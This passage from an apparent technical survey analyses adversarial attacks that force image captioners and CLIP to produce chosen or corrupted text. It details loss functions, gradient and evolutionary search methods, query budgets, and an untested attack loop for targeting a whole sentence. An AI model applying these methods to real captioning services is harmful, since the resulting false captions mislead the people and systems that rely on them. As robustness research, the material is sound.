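The second term in the brackets is the normaliser, which makes the probabilities add up to one. They treat it as a constant and conclude that maximising the likelihood amounts to maximising the sum of the target words' logits. But as Xu and colleagues pointed out, the normaliser contains the logits of the whole vocabulary, which change with the image. The logits also change with the earlier words of the sentence, so the normaliser differs even between two captions of the same image.

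Raising a word's logit can lower its probability if another word's logit rises more. Suppose the vocabulary has only two words. If the target word has a logit of 2 and the other word has a logit of 1, the target's probability is 0.73. If a new image raises these logits to 5 and 6, the target's probability drops to 0.27. A search that maximised the sum of the target words' logits would prefer the second image. Xu and colleagues tried this sum as an objective, and it succeeded less often than either the hinge loss or the log-likelihood.

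The hinge loss itself is sound, because it subtracts one logit from another at the same step, for the same image and after the same earlier words. Both log-probabilities contain the same normaliser, and it cancels:

$$\log p_t^{(k)} - \log p_t^{(S_t)} = z_t^{(k)} - z_t^{(S_t)}$$

Chen and colleagues give another reason for preferring logits, which applies to a loss built on raw probabilities but has little force against their log-likelihood loss. The derivative of a probability $p$ with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$. This is almost zero when $p$ is close to 0, so a gradient search would get almost no guidance on a very improbable word. The log-likelihood loss contains $\log p$, whose derivative with respect to the same logit is $1-p$. This is close to one for an improbable word and approaches zero only when the word is nearly certain. The argument does apply to the log-likelihood if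 a probability is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. In their own experiments on an undefended captioner, the logit and log-likelihood losses did about equally well.

As printed, the sum in the hinge loss also ends at the last real word, so it doesn't include the stop word as a target. The survey *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reprints the formula with the same limit. The printed loss does prevent the caption from ending too soon, because the stop word is among the rivals at every earlier step. But an image could satisfy it perfectly while the captioner continues to "a dog on a beach with a frisbee". Extending the sum to the stop word fixes this problem, which the log-likelihood loss doesn't have.

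In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the target was "A black and white photo of a group of people", with no full stop. The captioner's top caption matched it exactly, and its second choice was the same sentence with a full stop, which the captioner treats as one more word. The two captions differ only in what follows "people", which is the step the printed formula leaves out. The omission probably does little harm when the targets are the captioner's own captions, because they end where the model tends to end anyway, but this can't be relied on for an unusual target.

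### When beam search returns the target

If every word of the target, including the stop word, ranks first under teacher forcing, greedy decoding will produce the sentence, because the captioner feeds itself the same words. This doesn't guarantee that the target is the most likely of all captions, since greedy decoding can miss a more likely sentence. Chen and colleagues, whose original goal was to make the target the most likely caption, nonetheless treat the condition as sufficient.

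For the same reason, beam search can still produce a target sentence that greedy decoding misses. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (2016) reports that a beam of two typically worked best on MSCOCO. In the case where "running" has a probability of 0.5 and "on" has 0.4, the partial sentence "a dog running" has a probability of 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.315, and "a dog on" has 0.252. A beam of two keeps both if no other three-word partial sentence has a probability above 0.252.

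The rest of the target has a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.486, which brings it to 0.122. To lose to that, the best ending after "a dog running" must have a probability below 0.389. Suppose the best ending is "outside" and then the stop word:

- If "outside" has 0.5 and the stop word 0.7, "a dog running outside" ends at 0.110, and beam search returns the target.
- If "outside" has 0.6 and the stop word 0.7, the rival ends at 0.132, and beam search returns the rival. A wider beam doesn't help, because the target really is the less likely sentence.

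Beam search returns the target if each of its partial sentences stays among the best few and the finished sentence scores higher than every other finished sentence in the beam. Greedy decoding and plain beam search of any width are both guaranteed to return the target if its likelihood is above 0.5. Each of its words then also has a probability above 0.5 and so ranks first, and all other sentences together have a likelihood below 0.5.

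The guarantee fails if the captioner corrects for length. *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017) describes a common correction, which is to choose the sentence with the highest average log-probability per word. In the second case above, the captioner would then choose the longer target instead, because the target's six factors have a geometric mean of 0.70 and the rival's five have 0.67. The captioners with a minimum of five words would not return the rival either, because "a dog running outside" has only four.

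A wider beam might also make a long target less likely to be output by letting in a short rival. *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) explains that a narrow beam can discard a short output early even if it has the highest score of all. In its example, an empty translation starts at position 622, where greedy search would never find it. The effect seems to be weak in captioning, at least on average. *Leveraging Sentence Similarity in Natural Language Generation* (2019) reports captions averaging 8.41 words with greedy decoding, 9.18 with a beam of 10, and 9.11 with a beam of 100.

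### Keywords in any position

An attacker may not care about the exact sentence as long as certain words appear in it. For this purpose Chen and colleagues define a loss for a set of keywords $K_1, \dots, K_M$. For each keyword they compute the hinge term at every position in the caption and keep only the smallest:

$$L_{\text{key}}(I) = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \min_{t}\ \max\Big\{-\epsilon,\ \max_{k \neq K_j} z_t^{(k)} - z_t^{(K_j)}\Big\}$$

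Each keyword is therefore scored at the position where it comes closest to ranking first, and the captioner can generate the other words. With the keywords "dog", "cat" and "frisbee", the captioner produced "A dog and a cat are playing with a frisbee." for a photograph of a cake.

Two keywords can compete for the same position. Suppose that "dog" has a probability of 0.45 as the second word and "cat" has 0.44. The hinge term is −0.02 for "dog" and 0.02 for "cat", so the loss looks almost satisfied, but only one of them can be the second word. Chen and colleagues call this keyword collision. Their remedy is a gate, a function that they apply to each hinge term before taking the minimum:

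$$g_{t,j}(x) = \begin{cases} A & \text{if another keyword ranks first at position } t \\ x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $A$ is a number much larger than ordinary logits. When "dog" ranks first in the second position, the value for "cat" there becomes $A$, so the minimum for "cat" must come from another position. Chen and colleagues also give a log-probability version of the loss, in which each keyword is scored at its most probable position and the gate sets the probability at a blocked position to zero.

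Another difficulty is that teacher forcing needs an input sentence, and here the sentence is unknown. Chen and colleagues start with the caption of the unaltered photograph. After every five steps, they run the captioner on the current image and use its new caption as the input. The loss therefore changes during the search, and a keyword that ranked first after the old caption's words may not rank first after the new ones. For an evolutionary search, it would be cleaner to caption each candidate first and compute the loss with that caption as the input. Each candidate would then have one definite score, although the score could jump whenever a small change to the image altered an early word.

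### Partial captions

A keyword loss leaves the position of each word open. Xu and colleagues instead fix words at particular positions and leave the others free, as in "a dog _ a beach". The probability of such a partial caption is the sum over every way of filling the gaps:

$$p(S_O \mid I) = \sum_{S_H} p(S_O, S_H \mid I)$$

$S_O$ stands for the fixed words and $S_H$ for the free, or hidden, ones. With one hidden word, the sum has one term for each word in the vocabulary. With three hidden words and the 8,857-word vocabulary that Bengio and colleagues used, it would have about 700 billion terms, so Xu and colleagues try two approximations.

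The first is a form of expectation maximisation, a standard method for optimising a probability when part of the data is unknown. It uses a set of guesses $q$, which assigns probabilities to the possible words in each gap, and relies on this identity:

$$\log p(S_O \mid I) = \sum_{S_H} q(S_H) \log \frac{p(S_O, S_H \mid I)}{q(S_H)} + \text{KL}\big(q \,\Vert\, p(S_H \mid S_O, I)\big)$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the guesses are from the true probabilities of the hidden words. It is never negative, so the first term is a lower bound on the quantity the attacker wants to raise. The method alternates between an expectation step, which improves the guesses while the image is held fixed, and a maximisation step, which changes the image while the guesses are held fixed. The maximisation step raises the bound minus a penalty for visible change. To keep the sum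 manageable, Xu and colleagues consider only the three most probable words for each hidden word, which leaves 27 combinations when three words are hidden.

The guesses are rougher than the identity suggests, because they treat the gaps as independent and the printed update for a gap uses only the words before it. In "a _ on a beach", the guess depends on which words tend to follow "a" and not on "beach", although a person filling the gap would use the whole sentence. The bound holds for any guesses, but poor ones can leave it far below the true value. This may partly explain why attacks with more gaps in an otherwise fixed sentence failed more often. Xu and colleagues attribute those failures to the uncertainty that a free word passes on to the fixed words after it. With no gaps, the objective is the log-likelihood.

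Their second method is a structural support vector machine with latent variables. A support vector machine looks for a solution that separates the right answer from the wrong ones by a margin. Here the answers are whole sentences (hence "structural"), and the latent variables are the free words. The loss to minimise is

$$\lambda \lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 - \max_{S_H} \log p(S_O, S_H \mid I) + \max_{\hat{S}} \big[ \log p(\hat{S} \mid I) + \Delta(S_O, \hat{S}_O) \big]$$

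where $I$ now includes the change $\delta$, $\lambda$ weights the penalty on that change, and $\hat{S}$ ranges over all sentences. The function $\Delta$ adds a bonus, 1 in most of the experiments, for each fixed position where $\hat{S}$ has a different word. The search repeats three operations:

1. Fill the gaps in the target with the words that make it most likely.
2. Find the strongest competing sentence, counting the bonus.
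3. Change the image to make the target more likely and the competitor less likely.

Because of the bonus, a competitor with one wrong word stops mattering only when the target is at least 2.7 times as likely. The margin resembles the $\epsilon$ of Chen and colleagues, but it applies to complete sentences. In the example, their hinge loss compares "on" with "running" and ignores what follows "running". The structural loss includes what follows, so it compares the target's 0.122 with the 0.110 or 0.132 of "a dog running outside", which is closer to what decides the outcome of beam search.

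In practice, Xu and colleagues build the competing sentence one word at a time, always taking the most likely next word. This can miss the strongest competitor, just as greedy decoding can miss the best caption, so the target may not be the most likely sentence even when the structural loss is satisfied. Neither method was consistently better, and they caution that the comparison depends on the settings.

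### Scores from the caption alone

All these losses need the captioner's probabilities. With text-only access, the attacker can only compare the caption with the target sentence, and Zeng and colleagues use two such comparisons. The first counts matching words, with synonyms from the dictionary WordNet counting as matches. If $m$ words match, precision $P$ is $m$ divided by the length of the caption, and recall $R$ is $m$ divided by the length of the target. With the settings they chose, the score is

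$$F = \Big(1 - 0.5\,\big(\tfrac{b}{m}\big)^3\Big)\,\frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

where $b$ is the number of unbroken blocks that the matching words form. The first factor lowers the score when the right words appear in scattered places. For the caption "a dog running outside" and the target "a dog on a beach", two words match in one block. Precision is 2/4, recall is 2/5, and the score is 0.42.

The second comparison turns each sentence into a vector using the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with texts. The score is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it is zero when they point the same way. A caption that shares the target's meaning but few of its words, such as "a puppy by the sea", can still get partial credit. Zeng and colleagues use the word count while they collect words for the target, and the CLIP distance for the attack.

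The two text scores change only when the caption changes. On the example image, the probability of "on" could rise from 0.1 to 0.49 while that of "running" stayed at 0.5. The hinge term for "on" would fall from 1.61 to 0.02, but a greedy captioner would still return "a dog running outside", so both text scores would stay the same.

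## Evolving an image against a captioner

An attacker with score access could evolve a fooling image for a sentence much as for a class, using the sentence likelihood in place of the class probability. Nguyen and colleagues tested the evolution on classifiers, and Chen and colleagues tested the sentence score in a gradient attack. Nobody seems to have combined the two, although *CaptionFool* names evolutionary algorithms as one way to search for a specific caption. The loop below is therefore untested. The evolutionary attacks that people have run on captioners start from photographs and use only the output text.

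### A loop for one sentence

1. Choose an encoding and create some starting images. For Show, Attend and Tell, an image can be a list of 150,528 colour values, a CPPN that draws 224 by 224 pixels, or a black canvas that the search changes one pixel at a time, as in SPOOF.
2. Mutate a copy of one of the images.
3. Draw the copy, round its colours to values that an image file can store, and run it through the encoder once.
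4. Feed the decoder the target sentence word by word and add up the log-probabilities of its words, including the stop word. The sum is the copy's fitness.
5. Keep the copy if it is fitter than its parent, and discard it otherwise.
6. Whenever the best image improves, let the captioner describe it in the normal way. Stop if the caption is the target sentence or the query budget has run out. Otherwise go back to step 2.

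Step 6 is necessary because a rising likelihood doesn't guarantee that the captioner will produce the target sentence. It adds little computation because most mutations fail, so the best image rarely changes.

Hard attention makes the scores noisy, so an image can get the top score through a lucky draw and then stay in place over better images. Rescoring the top image from time to time guards against this.

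### What each evaluation costs

A classifier returns the probabilities of all its classes in a single pass, so MAP-Elites can compare an image with 1,000 champions for the price of one. A captioner can score any sentence, but each sentence needs its own pass through the decoder. Let $E$ be the cost of running the encoder on one image, $D$ the cost of one decoder step, and $N_k$ the number of words in sentence $k$, counting the stop word. Scoring $M$ images on $K$ sentences then costs

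$$M\Big(E + D\sum_{k=1}^{K} N_k\Big)$$

Scoring an image against a single ten-word target takes one encoder pass and 11 decoder steps. In the older captioners, the encoder accounts for most of the computation, so this takes only slightly more computation than querying a classifier. An archive of 1,000 such sentences would require 11,000 decoder steps per image.

Some of that work can be shared. All the sentences use the same image features, and sentences that begin alike, such as "a dog on a beach" and "a dog on a sofa", need separate steps only from the point where they differ. A transformer can also process all the words of a known sentence at once. But in current vision-language models the decoder is usually much larger than the encoder, so a large archive of sentences would still need a lot of computation.

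The number of requests also depends on how the attacker gets the probabilities. If a service returns them only for the next word after a given text, scoring a ten-word target takes 11 requests per image.

### A query budget from the classifier experiments

The query counts in the re-implementation by Gupta, Adami and Dolson can serve as starting points: 2,000 per class for CPPN evolution, 8,000 for direct evolution and 50,000 for SPOOF. If the same counts applied to captioning, one target sentence would require 2,000, 8,000 or 50,000 encoder passes. A ten-word target would add 22,000, 88,000 or 550,000 decoder steps.

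The two smaller figures are probably far too low for a single sentence, because both seem to be averages over a shared archive. In the original experiments, CPPN evolution ran for 5,000 generations and direct evolution for 20,000. Both per-class figures match a total of 400 images per generation divided by 1,000 classes. If so, about two million CPPN images competed for each class's place in the archive, rather than 2,000. A search for one sentence has no other targets to share its images with. The figure for SPOOF carries over more directly, since SPOOF runs a separate search for each class.

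The loss (negative log-probability) also starts higher for a target sentence than for a target class. A classifier that spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 classes gives each a loss of 6.9. A captioner with a perplexity of 7 gives a ten-word human caption a loss of about 21, even for the photograph the caption describes. The loss would normally be higher still for an image of noise.

However, the target sentence doesn't need a probability near 100%, which was the goal in the classifier experiments. Greedy decoding returns the sentence as soon as each of its words ranks first. The word patterns the decoder has learned also help, because after "a dog on a" only a limited range of nouns is likely, whatever the image shows. Nobody has measured the combined effect of these differences. A reasonable starting budget for one short sentence is 50,000 images, but this could easily be wrong by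 a factor of ten in either direction.

### What can stall the search

Teacher forcing allows the later words of the target to improve while an earlier word is still wrong, so the search can get stuck. Suppose the target is "two giraffes standing in a field". On the best image so far, "two" has a probability of 0.3, behind "a" with 0.6, while the other five words and the stop word have 0.95 each. The target's likelihood is 0.22, but a greedy captioner starts with "a" and so cannot produce the target.

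A mutation then raises "two" to 0.52 and lowers "giraffes" to 0.52. Every word of the target now ranks first, so greedy decoding would produce the whole sentence. But the likelihood has dropped to 0.21, so the search discards the image. A search using the hinge loss of Chen and colleagues, with the margin set to zero, would keep it, because the loss would fall from 0.69 to 0. An attacker could also start with only the first word as the target and add the next word each time the captioner produces all the words so far.

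Function words such as "a" and "on" can also mislead the search. In the earlier example of "a dog on a beach", the grey image gave "dog" a probability of 0.02 and "beach" 0.01. If the search made both articles, "on" and the stop word certain, the sentence would become 30 times as likely without "dog" or "beach" becoming any more likely. These gains end once the function words and the stop word are certain, but by then the population may be full of copies of an image that doesn't help with the nouns. Giving the nouns more weight would counter this, but the caption might then have the right nouns in the wrong sentence.

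An archive of sentences can also lose its variety. An image that scores well on "a dog on a beach" will probably score well on "a dog on the beach" and "a dog standing on a beach", so one image and its near-copies can fill all three places and provide few new starting points for other targets. Much the same happened with the lizard classes in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments.

Similar sentences also split probability between them, as dog breeds do in a classifier. An attacker who cares only about the meaning can use the summed likelihood of several wordings as the fitness, which requires one decoder pass per wording.

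### Ask, Attend, Attack

The closest published experiment with a chosen sentence is by Zeng and colleagues. Their method, Ask, Attend, Attack, evolves a perturbed photograph using only the captioner's text output. They attacked the captioner Show, Attend and Tell and also ViT-GPT2, whose encoder and decoder are both transformers. The photographs came from Flickr30k, a collection of 31,783 captioned images. They left out photographs that the captioner already described badly.

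In the Ask stage, the attacker chooses a general subject, such as "animal" or "photograph". The method makes 40 noisy copies of the photograph, captions them all, and evolves them towards captions that match the subject. It uses differential evolution, which builds mutations from the differences between existing candidates. For each copy, it picks three images $x_{r1}$, $x_{r2}$ and $x_{r3}$ at random from the population and computes a new value for every pixel and colour channel:

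$$v = x_{r1} + F\,(x_{r2} - x_{r3})$$

with $F$ set to 0.7. The new candidate takes each value from $v$ with a probability of 70% and otherwise keeps the old one. As the images in the population become more alike, the differences between them shrink, and so do the mutations.

During this stage, the method collects the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the captions of the surviving copies. The attacker then writes the target sentence from these words. A vague subject gives the attacker more words to choose from. With an average change of 25 per pixel, "animal" yielded about 90 words, while the sentence "a dog is running after a cat" yielded about 80.

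The Attend stage determines where to change the photograph using Grad-CAM, which shows how much each part of an image contributes to a classifier's score for a class. Since the captioner's internals are hidden, Zeng and colleagues apply Grad-CAM to a separate classifier, ResNet-50, using the ImageNet class whose name is closest in meaning to the target sentence. This produces a heatmap $A$ with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel.

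In the Attack stage, the method again creates 40 noisy copies, but now the heatmap limits the noise at each pixel. Where the heatmap is zero, all the copies have the same value as the photograph. The differences between them are then zero too, so evolution never changes that pixel. The mutation also pulls each candidate $x_j$ towards the best one found so far:

$$v_j = x_j + F\,(x_{r1} - x_{r2}) + F\,(x_{\text{best}} - x_j)$$

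The fitness is the CLIP distance between the caption and the target sentence. A mutated copy replaces its parent if its caption is at least as close to the target. Accepting ties matters when the attacker sees only the caption text, because most small changes to the image leave the caption unchanged. The population can then drift through images with the same caption until a mutation produces a better caption, although nothing guides the drift toward the target.

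### How well the attack worked

Zeng and colleagues report how similar the final captions were to the target sentences, but not how often the two were identical. The table gives their results for an average change of up to 25 per pixel. METEOR measures word overlap, counting synonyms as matches and taking word order into account. The CLIP score is one minus the CLIP distance. Both scores have a maximum of 1.

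| Attack | ViT-GPT2, METEOR | ViT-GPT2, CLIP | Show, Attend and Tell, METEOR | Show, Attend and Tell, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 0.201 | 0.640 | 0.210 | 0.646 |
| Best attack using the captioner's encoder | 0.433 | 0.832 | 0.401 | 0.794 |
| Ask, Attend, Attack | 0.696 | 0.952 | 0.855 | 0.964 |
| Without the heatmap | 0.541 | 0.854 | 0.642 | 0.841 |
| Without the collected words | 0.398 | 0.795 | 0.364 | 0.754 |

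The CLIP scores are less impressive than they look, because even the captions of the original photographs score about 0.64. Those captions score lower on METEOR, where the full attack on Show, Attend and Tell still reaches 0.855. This is good evidence that an evolutionary search can push this captioner close to a chosen sentence without access to its probabilities.

These high scores depend more on choosing target sentences that suit the photograph than on the heatmap. When the targets did not come from the collected words, METEOR fell to 0.364 for Show, Attend and Tell and 0.398 for ViT-GPT2, below the scores of the attacks that used the captioner's encoder. Zeng and colleagues describe these other targets only as random words, so some may also have been odd sentences, but the single examples described earlier also suggest that the fit between target and photograph matters. Mixing words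 collected for two subjects caused errors too. When the target was "a camera is flying through the air", the captioner produced "a man is holding a camera".

The attacks that use the encoder are also limited because they need a picture of the target sentence to imitate, which Zeng and colleagues made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The captioner may describe that picture differently from the target sentence. For the target "a man is watching tv", the generated picture was accurate, but its caption was "a man sitting on a chair next to a fire hydrant". Even a perfect imitation of that picture's features would have produced the wrong sentence. The evolutionary search avoids this problem by comparing captions directly.

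The changes to the photographs were large. An average change of 25 is about a tenth of the usual colour scale from 0 to 255. With a limit of 15, METEOR was lower, at 0.617 for Show, Attend and Tell and 0.556 for ViT-GPT2. Zeng and colleagues also show that attacks fail when the change is too small.

### How many captions the attack needed

Against ViT-GPT2, the Attack stage took 46 iterations on average before it stopped improving. With 40 images per iteration, this comes to about 1,860 captions. The number of iterations varied widely, with a standard deviation of 37. The Ask stage also needs captions, but Zeng and colleagues don't give a total for it.

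The reported timings suggest that some attacks took longer. With a population of 40, one iteration took 1.14 seconds, so 46 iterations would take about 53 seconds. But in the example where similarity is plotted against time, the attack took 151 seconds to reach a CLIP score of 0.951. Either that time includes the earlier stages, or the search ran for about 130 iterations and used about 5,300 captions. One attack with access to the encoder levelled off at 0.82 after 29 seconds, and another at 0.85 after 97 seconds.

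Even 5,300 queries is few for a search over 196,608 colour values with so little feedback. The SPOOF experiments allowed nearly ten times as many queries per class and gave the search access to the probabilities. The low count doesn't mean that sentences are easier targets than classes, because Ask, Attend, Attack starts from a photograph, picks targets that are already nearby, and gets credit for a caption that is only similar to the target.

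The choice of evolutionary algorithm also affected the results. A genetic algorithm, which mainly recombines existing candidates, stopped improving after 15 iterations, at a METEOR score of 0.327. Differential evolution without the pull towards the best candidate took 57 iterations and reached 0.538, compared with 0.696 for the version that Zeng and colleagues chose. Population size mattered too. In one example, populations of 10 and 20 got stuck at CLIP scores of 0.8 and 0.9, while populations larger than 40 produced the target sentence exactly. A small population can save queries, but the search may run out of variety before it reaches the target.

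Starting the same attack from noise instead of a photograph could be much harder. If the captioner gives all the first 40 images the same caption, they all have the same fitness, so selection can't favour any of them. Larger or more regular patterns, such as those CPPNs generate, might produce more varied captions at the start, but nobody seems to have tried this.

### AICAttack, which only damages the caption

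*AICAttack* also uses differential evolution against Show, Attend and Tell, but the attack is untargeted. The search tries to minimise its fitness function, the BLEU score of the caption against human descriptions of the photograph.

The method first adds up the attention weights of a captioner such as Show, Attend and Tell over all the words of the caption, and chooses pixels to change from the half of the image with the highest totals. It then evolves the positions and colours of 500 pixels for Show, Attend and Tell, or 1,000 for BLIP, a newer captioner that takes larger images. No colour value may change by more than 50. Attention weights are internal information, so the paper's claim that the method needs no internal information from the attacked captioner holds only if the weights come from a different model.

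On the MSCOCO photographs, the attack lowered the BLEU-2 score of Show, Attend and Tell by 0.188, from about 0.50, and its BLEU-4 score by 0.131, from 0.25. BLIP's BLEU-2 score fell less, by 0.104 from about 0.49. Choosing pixels by attention weight made little difference on Show, Attend and Tell, since changing randomly selected pixels lowered BLEU-2 by 0.179. It helped more on BLIP, where changing random pixels lowered the score by only 0.073.

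AICAttack's search gained little after five iterations. The paper doesn't give the population size needed to calculate the number of queries, but five iterations is far below the average of 46 for Ask, Attend, Attack. A large difference is to be expected, because AICAttack only needs the image to produce any one of countless wrong captions. It is therefore evidence that evolution can disturb a captioner by changing few pixels, but almost none about making a chosen sentence likely.

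### Evolving a generator's code against CLIP

One evolutionary experiment starts from random values and aims at chosen texts, but it attacks CLIP rather than a captioner. It appears in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger, Kun and colleagues, 2023). CLIP scores an image and a text by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Like a captioner, it can score any text, but it scores the whole text at once and cannot write one.

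Freiberger and colleagues looked for a single image that would score highly for many texts at the same time. If $s(x, c_k)$ is the score of image $x$ for text $c_k$, the fitness is the lowest score in the set:

$$f(x) = \min_{k}\ s(x, c_k)$$

They preferred the minimum to an average because an image can raise the average by matching a few texts very well and the others poorly. Taking the minimum could also help with the words of a sentence. In the giraffe example, the probability of the least likely word rises from 0.3 to 0.52, so a search that used this probability as its fitness would keep the image that a search using the likelihood would reject. However, this fitness wouldn't increase if only the other words became more likely.

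Freiberger and colleagues evolved a short code that a decoder turns into an image, instead of evolving the pixels directly. The decoder comes from Stable Diffusion's variational autoencoder, a network trained to compress images into such codes and reconstruct them. They did not use the rest of the generator. The code for an image of 336 by 336 pixels has 7,056 numbers, while the image has 338,688.

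The code was evolved with CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). At each iteration, it draws a few dozen candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, scores them, and moves the centre of the distribution towards the better ones. It also learns which numbers should change together, and stores this in a matrix with one entry for each pair of numbers. The matrix has about 50 million entries for the code, but would need over 100 billion for the pixels.

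Freiberger and colleagues say more generally that the input of a modern network is too large for an evolutionary strategy to search directly. This is true of the standard form of CMA-ES but not of evolutionary search in general, since the direct evolution and SPOOF experiments fooled classifiers by changing pixels.

They tested the method on the titles and artists of ten famous paintings. CLIP scored each real painting between 0.27 and 0.33 for its own title and artist. The evolved image scored between 0.32 and 0.38 across the ten, matching or beating each real painting. An image of random noise scored no more than 0.18. An image that Freiberger and colleagues optimised with gradients scored much higher than the evolved one, at 0.54 or 0.55.

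Freiberger and colleagues next targeted 25 randomly chosen ImageNet classes with one image. The evolved image scored higher than 97.92% of the real photographs of those classes, and the image optimised with gradients scored higher than 99.92%. On average, the evolved image also outscored 74.02% of the photographs in the other 975 classes, which the search had not targeted. They attribute this to related meanings among the classes.

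Evolution used many more queries than the gradient method, which took 1,000 iterations on a single image. The search for the paintings ran for 18,000 iterations with about 31 candidates each, or roughly 560,000 images. The ImageNet search ran for 50,000 iterations with about 28 candidates each, or 1.4 million images. That is 56,000 images for each of the 25 classes, which is close to SPOOF's budget, but the comparison is loose because one image had to satisfy all 25 classes together.

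The evolved code could be the encoding in step 1 of the loop for captioners. It has far fewer numbers to search than a list of pixels, and changing one of them alters a whole patch of the image. However, an encoding made to reconstruct photographs might also make it easier for the search to draw what the sentence describes, and then the caption would be correct.

Success against CLIP also doesn't guarantee success against a captioner. Freiberger and colleagues only needed a text to match their image better than it matched real photographs. For a captioner to write a chosen sentence, it has to give each word a higher probability than every other word in its vocabulary. An image with a high CLIP score for "a dog on a beach" could still be captioned "a brown dog".

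### Later attacks

Recent work on vision-language models has not continued the search from noise either. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) tries to make commercial models produce chosen descriptions, but it doesn't use evolution. It optimises a perturbed photograph on other models, which the attacker can inspect, and relies on the attack transferring to the commercial ones.

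Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, returned to evolution but combined it with gradients. Their attack, CoEvoAttack, is designed to make a model mistake an object in a photograph for something else, such as a dog for a cat. They tested it on three vision-language models (Florence-2, OFA and UnifiedIO-2) and four tasks, including captioning. The attacker chooses the new category but not the sentence, so the method is closer to a keyword attack than to one that targets a complete sentence.

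CoEvoAttack keeps a population of changes to the pixels inside the object's bounding box. It improves each of them with gradient steps and also selects, mutates and recombines them. The loss for a change is

$$1 - \text{sim}(z, e^{+}) + \frac{h}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{sim}(z, e_k^{-})$$

where $z$ is the model's feature vector for the changed object, $e^{+}$ is the text vector of the new category, and sim is a measure of similarity. The vectors $e_k^{-}$ lie close to the text vector of the original category, and $h$ sets how strongly the attack pushes the object away from them. A separate evolutionary search finds these vectors before the search on the image begins.

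The loss uses the features that the model shares across all four tasks, so one image can affect several of them. Because the loss doesn't include any words of the caption, the attacker has no direct control over how the captioner phrases its mistake.

Lin and colleagues argue that a population is more likely to find a strong attack than a single gradient search from one random start. In a simplified case where each start succeeds independently with probability $p$, at least one of $n$ starts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^n$, which is 65% for $p = 0.1$ and $n = 10$. But ten searches take ten times as much computation as one, and ten separate gradient searches would have the same 65% chance. The argument therefore supports trying several starting points, but evolution improves on separate searches only if mutation and recombination find images that those searches would miss.

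## Using gradients in place of evolution

Evolution changes an image at random and keeps the changes that help. An attacker with gradient access can calculate which changes will help before making any. The gradient of the sentence score contains one number for every colour value in the image, and each number shows how a tiny increase in that value would change the score. The attacker shifts all the values slightly in the directions that improve the score, computes the gradient for the new image, and repeats.

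### How the gradient reaches the pixels

Backpropagation, which is also used to train neural networks, computes this gradient by applying the chain rule at each layer, from the word probabilities back to the pixels.

When the score is the log-likelihood, the gradient calculation starts at the logits. Raising the logit of a target word with probability $p$ increases its log-probability at a rate of $1-p$, while raising any other word's logit lowers it at a rate equal to that other word's probability. On the grey image in the earlier example, $1-p$ was 0.98 for "dog" and 0.4 for the first "a", so improbable words have more influence on the image update without any special weighting.

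For Show and Tell, write $v$ for the feature vector of the image, $z_t$ for the logits at step $t$, $p_t$ for the probabilities, and $y_t$ for a vector with 1 at the target word and 0 everywhere else. The gradient is then

$$\nabla_I \log p(S \mid I) = \left(\frac{\partial v}{\partial I}\right)^{\!\top} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \left(\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial v}\right)^{\!\top} (y_t - p_t)$$

Read from right to left, the formula starts with the error at each word, passes it back through the decoder to find how the features should change, adds up these changes over all the words, and passes the total back through the encoder to the pixels. The decoder receives $v$ only once, before the first word, so the error at the tenth word passes back through about ten LSTM steps and can shrink on the way.

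Show, Attend and Tell has a shorter route, because every word draws on the grid of feature vectors again. With soft attention, the decoder receives the weighted average $\hat{z}_t$ of the vectors $a_i$. If the previous hidden state is held fixed, the effect of one vector on this average works out as

$$\frac{\partial \hat{z}_t}{\partial a_i} = \alpha_{ti}\left[\mathbf{1} + (a_i - \hat{z}_t)\left(\frac{\partial e_{ti}}{\partial a_i}\right)^{\!\top}\right]$$

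where $\mathbf{1}$ is the identity matrix, $e_{ti}$ the attention score and $\alpha_{ti}$ the attention weight. The identity matrix accounts for changing what the decoder finds at position $i$, and the other term for drawing more or less attention to that position. The attention weight multiplies both. A position with a weight near zero therefore gets almost no direct signal from that word, even if a large change there would have helped.

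With hard attention, the decoder receives the vector of a single position drawn at random. The gradient shows how to improve that vector, but it can't show how to make the draw land elsewhere, because the drawn position changes in jumps. One remedy is to draw many sequences of positions $s$ and average

$$\nabla_I \log p(S \mid s, I) + \log p(S \mid s, I)\, \nabla_I \log p(s \mid I)$$

The second term favours sequences of positions that gave the target sentence a higher score. This average estimates the gradient of a lower bound on the log-likelihood, but the estimate is noisy and each draw takes another pass through the decoder. The attacker can also optimise the image with soft attention, but the image may not work when the model draws positions at random.

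### When to use gradients

Computing a gradient takes roughly twice as much computation as running the model forwards, however many pixels the image has. An attacker who can see the model's scores could estimate it by changing one colour value at a time. But an image for Show, Attend and Tell has 150,528 colour values, so a single step would take three times as many queries as a whole SPOOF run. The gradient search also did better than evolution in the attack on CLIP, with far fewer images.

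Gradients are the better choice when the attacker has the model's weights and a score that changes smoothly. A service that returns only captions or probabilities doesn't provide gradients. Even an attacker who has the weights gets no useful gradient from a score computed from the caption text, because the score is flat wherever the caption stays the same. Evolution can work with such scores, though slowly, and it can also try changes that look unhelpful judging only from images close to the current one.

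### Show-and-Fool

Chen and colleagues' attack, Show-and-Fool, minimises $c \cdot L(I+\delta) + \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2$, the weighted sum of the sentence loss and the distortion penalty. It uses Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each variable. The remaining practical problems are keeping the colours within their limits and choosing $c$.

The colour values must stay between −1 and 1, but a gradient step can push them outside. Chen and colleagues avoid this with the function tanh, which turns any number into one between −1 and 1. They set $y = \text{arctanh}(I)$ and optimise a new variable $w$, from which they compute the image:

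$$I + \delta = \tanh(w + y)$$

At $w = 0$ this is the original photograph, and every other $w$ also gives a valid image. The formula fails for pure black or white, where arctanh is infinite. Chaturvedi and Garain (2019) avoid this in *Mimic and Fool* by first multiplying the image by 0.9999.

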